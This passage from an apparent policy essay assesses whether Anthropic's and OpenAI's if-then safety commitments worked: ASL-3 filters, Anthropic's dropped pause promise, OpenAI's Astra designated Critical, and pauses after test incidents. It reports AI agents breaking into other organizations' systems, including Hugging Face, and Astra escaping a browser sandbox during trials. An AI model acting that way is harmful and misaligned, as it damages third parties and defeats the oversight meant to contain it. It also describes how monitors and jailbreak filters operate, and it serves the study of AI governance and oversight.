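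In a close race, a rival will often be about to pass a threshold, so the second clause could have applied much of the time. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the company had bound itself to pause.

### A precaution in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters on dangerous requests, controls on access and stronger security. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the case fell in the grey zone described earlier.

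This is the best example of a company doing roughly what it had said it would do. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, and the filters were ready when it needed them. But the response cost Anthropic fairly little compared with a pause, because it could go on selling its models with the filters switched on. The card experiments suggest that planners accept sacrifices of that size but balk at larger ones.

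It is harder to say whether Anthropic met its own standard for security because, according to Karnofsky, its staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought ASL-3 meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the model weights couldn't steal them. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the first standard unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the second even without its most ambitious measure, limiting how fast data could leave its network.

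### What the commitment did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky advised on the framework from inside Anthropic, and his account is the most detailed public description of how such a framework works in practice. He believes the framework made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, at least for requests about chemical and biological weapons.

Part of the reason is that researchers gave priority to developing better filters because the framework had created pressure for them. But Karnofsky puts a lot of the success down to coordination. Once the researchers had a filter that worked, other people had to:

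- build it into the systems that serve customers, and keep updating it as those systems changed
- make it fast and cheap enough to run all the time
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests it had blocked
- decide which customers could have an exemption
- get other companies that offered Anthropic's models to run the same filters

These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a common goal, some would have made an effort and others wouldn't, and a determined user would have found the gaps. The framework made resistance to jailbreaks a company goal. A Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that could affect it.

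Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. This made people consider the change more carefully, though it didn't forbid it.

This is good evidence that a company can find a substitute for the jogger's memory. A named officer, regular meetings and a report that someone has to update all make it less likely that a safeguard will be overlooked because no team took responsibility for it. It is much weaker evidence for the if-then form, because most of the work took place before the trigger. Staff were working towards a specific, public goal with something like a deadline, rather than responding to a cue. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to everyone knowing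 that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, and thinks the threat of a pause contributed less. A promise to make the filters work by a fixed date might have been just as effective.

The framework had a very different effect when the requirements were further away and harder to meet. Two of the higher thresholds concerned more dangerous weapons and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic hadn't spelled out the safeguards for these, but people generally understood that it would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that it amounted to a pause.

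Staff responded to this with less urgency than they had shown over the filters. Karnofsky says they could either gamble on long-shot projects or improve security bit by bit and hope that the deadline was further off than it looked. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he worried about the pressure's effect on its judgement.

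He compares this to running a race, where someone who tries to beat her personal best over five kilometres will run faster than someone who tries to break the world record. This is why he now prefers achievable goals.

Karnofsky led the work on the framework that replaced this one, and his account is very convenient for the new framework. He says that the old requirements Anthropic kept had worked, and that the ones it dropped had done harm. He is frank about some awkward things, such as the pressure on risk assessments and his doubts about whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort. His account also fits the card experiments. But he is one person describing one company, and he can't know how Anthropic would have behaved without a framework.

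### The promise withdrawn

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. The table summarizes the main differences, as Williams and Freund describe them.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Start with strong safeguards and perhaps lower them | Start with weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
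| Protecting weights from states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| How far ahead safeguards are specified | Two levels | One level |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

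Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. Williams and Freund note that it isn't clear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that remain.

In the row on automated research, the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model will probably meet the old description well before it meets the new one, so Anthropic moved the trigger further away as well as weakening a planned response.

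Anthropic saw that its triggers were approaching, weighed the downsides of its planned response, and decided not to be bound by it, so forgetting played no part. If-then plans probably can't prevent a company from changing its mind about such downsides, and Anthropic's decision is the strongest evidence in these episodes against the premise that companies fail in ways that such plans fix.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, but they became more positive as they studied it. They compare Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, even if this meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when this wasn't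 true. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and report more openly, which Williams and Freund think was the best option.

They still worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could use the update as an excuse to weaken those frameworks without reporting any more than they do now. They say Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases its most capable models. And if the company thinks the problem is collective, they argue, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

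Other critics say that Anthropic broke its word. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. Others say that people relied on the promise when they decided where to work. They also argue that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Some of these critics credit Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly ignoring the promise on the day of a launch.

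Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and that he never thought of a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such frameworks. He also disputes that the company can revise its framework at any time, since this revision took a year of hard work. The old framework does seem to have been hard to change, but Anthropic replaced it before it had to keep the framework's most demanding promise.

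### OpenAI and a response it hadn't written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. For a model at the lower one, High, OpenAI must have strong security during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before wide use within the company. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments with this release, according to Fortune (2026).

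A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, without human help. It is also at that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI plans to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for such a model.

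So OpenAI had a detailed trigger but did not yet have the main part of the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed this out. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still using the 2025 version almost 16 months later, when it had a model that might have reached that level.

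This looks like the kind of failure that if-then plans are good at preventing, though OpenAI may have had reasons for the delay that it hasn't made public. Writing a standard is far easier than pausing, and the company had a natural cue for it. Its plan could have been "if we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, then the head of security will draft the Critical standard within three months". GPT-5.3-Codex would have triggered this plan in February, and the draft would have been ready in May.

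On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It tightened security, began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model could use tools, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

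OpenAI acted quickly and, like Anthropic, treated doubt as a reason for more safeguards, but it didn't halt all development of Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the requirements, while a significant amount of other work was still on hold.

It is debatable whether this was what the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the requirement as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune (2026) described it as a commitment to pause development. The framework uses the word "halt", which is closer to Fortune's description. In OpenAI's defence, "cannot rule out" doesn't mean the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI had not yet made a formal finding. Read literally,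 the framework also requires the halt to last only until OpenAI has *specified* its standards, which it could do quickly. However, another passage calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, and for extra safeguards during its development.

On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

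OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days, while Anthropic's question about biological weapons was still open after nine months. This is probably because of what each company had to test. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it got in, but nobody can let a novice make a real weapon. A trigger about cyberattacks is therefore closer to a cue that people can perceive, although OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as "many" critical systems.

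OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to a wider group of people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

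When OpenAI tested attempts to jailbreak its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one request in 12 still got past Astra itself, though OpenAI has other filters behind it. A standard written in advance could have settled whether this is good enough. Instead, OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient in the weeks before a launch. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

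The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI didn't invoke this exception in its statements about Astra before the launch. It accepted some delay and a restricted product instead, which counts in favour of its commitment. The delay lasted only weeks, however, so OpenAI didn't face anything like the choice that Anthropic expected.

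### Pauses that no threshold called for

Several times in 2026, AI models from the two companies got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's most serious incident was in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved.

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any way that let them execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then allowed this work to resume piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

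OpenAI did more than it had promised, because no trigger in its framework clearly called for these pauses. The closest trigger is evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, and the planned response is to check that evidence and review the safeguards. The framework also lists the danger that a model could get around the barriers meant to contain it, which would make other risks harder to control, but only as a reason for safeguards at the High level. It doesn't specify what OpenAI should do if those safeguards fail.

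Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. By then it had dropped its promise to pause, and version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, doesn't list cyberattacks among its risk categories. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause on its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed.

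These pauses complicate the case for if-then commitments, because they suggest that companies sometimes stop without one. An incident has advantages as a trigger because it happens at a definite time, needs far less interpretation than a test score, and may become known to outsiders even if the company doesn't disclose it. But it comes too late, since capability thresholds are meant to prompt action before a model has done any harm.

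They also make it difficult to tell why OpenAI slowed down in August. In its post of 18 August, the company gave both the incident and the doubts about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause. In its post of 1 September, it linked the pause to the incident. According to Fortune, OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Without the incident, OpenAI might have paused less work, or none.

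Axios reported another explanation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This is worded as an if-then commitment, but the trigger is how the company's leaders feel. Their feeling may well have been sincere, but nobody else could have known in advance when they would have it.

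The incident is better evidence for the value of noticing. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The company had been monitoring only the kinds of work it considered riskiest, not every test in which models could use tools. It believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI seems to have had a suitable safeguard and failed to use it where it was needed, which is different from deciding that safety was too expensive.

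One of OpenAI's new rules resembles a psychologist's if-then plan more closely than anything else in these episodes. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI described a system that monitors models as they train and take tests. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The trigger is a page, the response is small enough to carry out at once, and the default when in doubt is to pause. The main demand on resources is the monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

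The hospital studies suggest that this rule could fail if staff tell themselves they have the situation under control, or hesitate to stop a colleague's expensive experiment. But a 30-minute limit leaves them less time to talk themselves out of pausing, and an hour's pause disrupts a company far less than a postponed launch. The evidence on individuals is most encouraging for this kind of commitment.

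OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but doesn't name a threshold or a clause. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model at the High level or above without sufficient safeguards, and a successor to Astra would presumably be at the Critical level, so the decision fits the written rule. It also fits Altman's looser description, and we can't tell which of them led to the decision.

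The November post describes a different system, in which OpenAI now requires a safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use, and again when it moves to public use. The move itself is the cue, so, as with testing on a fixed schedule, nobody has to notice a crossed threshold first. People still have to decide what counts as safe enough, and they may be under as much pressure as those who used to interpret the test scores.

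### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Trigger written in advance | Response written in advance | Response carried out on time | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, but staff read the security standard differently | Yes for the filters; for security, it depends on the reading | Version 3.0 kept these safeguards |
| Anthropic, higher thresholds, February 2026 | Yes | Pause if safeguards weren't ready; the safeguards themselves were vague | Never put to the test | Yes, before the trigger |
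| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex at High, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| OpenAI, Astra at Critical, August 2026 | Yes | A halt until OpenAI had specified standards | Partly during development; OpenAI says yes for release | Rewrite announced after the trigger |
| OpenAI, pause after the July incident | Only for a review of safeguards | No pause | Paused after finding out, a week late | The same rewrite |
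| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra held back, autumn 2026 | OpenAI named none, but a general rule fits | No release without sufficient safeguards | Apparently | The same rewrite |

The last column should be read with care because when a company changes its rules just after a model has triggered them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A rewrite can strengthen a commitment, and OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach that built on the existing one. Anthropic's change came earlier, which makes it more honest in one way, but the company was plainly thinking about the burdens the old text would soon have imposed.

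This table can't be used to estimate an effect size like the ones for individuals. That would require comparing companies that have if-then commitments with similar companies that have only general pledges, where both groups face similar models and pressure from rivals. The table covers only two companies, and both have if-then commitments.

There are also far too few cases. If we counted four episodes and judged that the company had kept its word in three, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 19% and 99%. A study would need more than 200 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average one for behaviour in individuals (d = 0.27), and only about a dozen companies have published a framework.

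More episodes wouldn't help much if they came to light in the same way. Companies decide for themselves whether a model has met a trigger, and usually whether the response was good enough. If a company wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it makes no announcement, so the case can't appear in the table. Karnofsky describes the pressure to reach that conclusion, which is a good reason to think such cases may exist. The episodes also aren't independent, since half of the rows concern OpenAI in the months after a single incident, and companies copy each other's frameworks.

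A complete record of threshold decisions would be more useful than a longer list of pauses. If companies showed outside reviewers every model they had tested, including those they judged safe, the reviewers could at least count how often a company came close to its trigger and did nothing.
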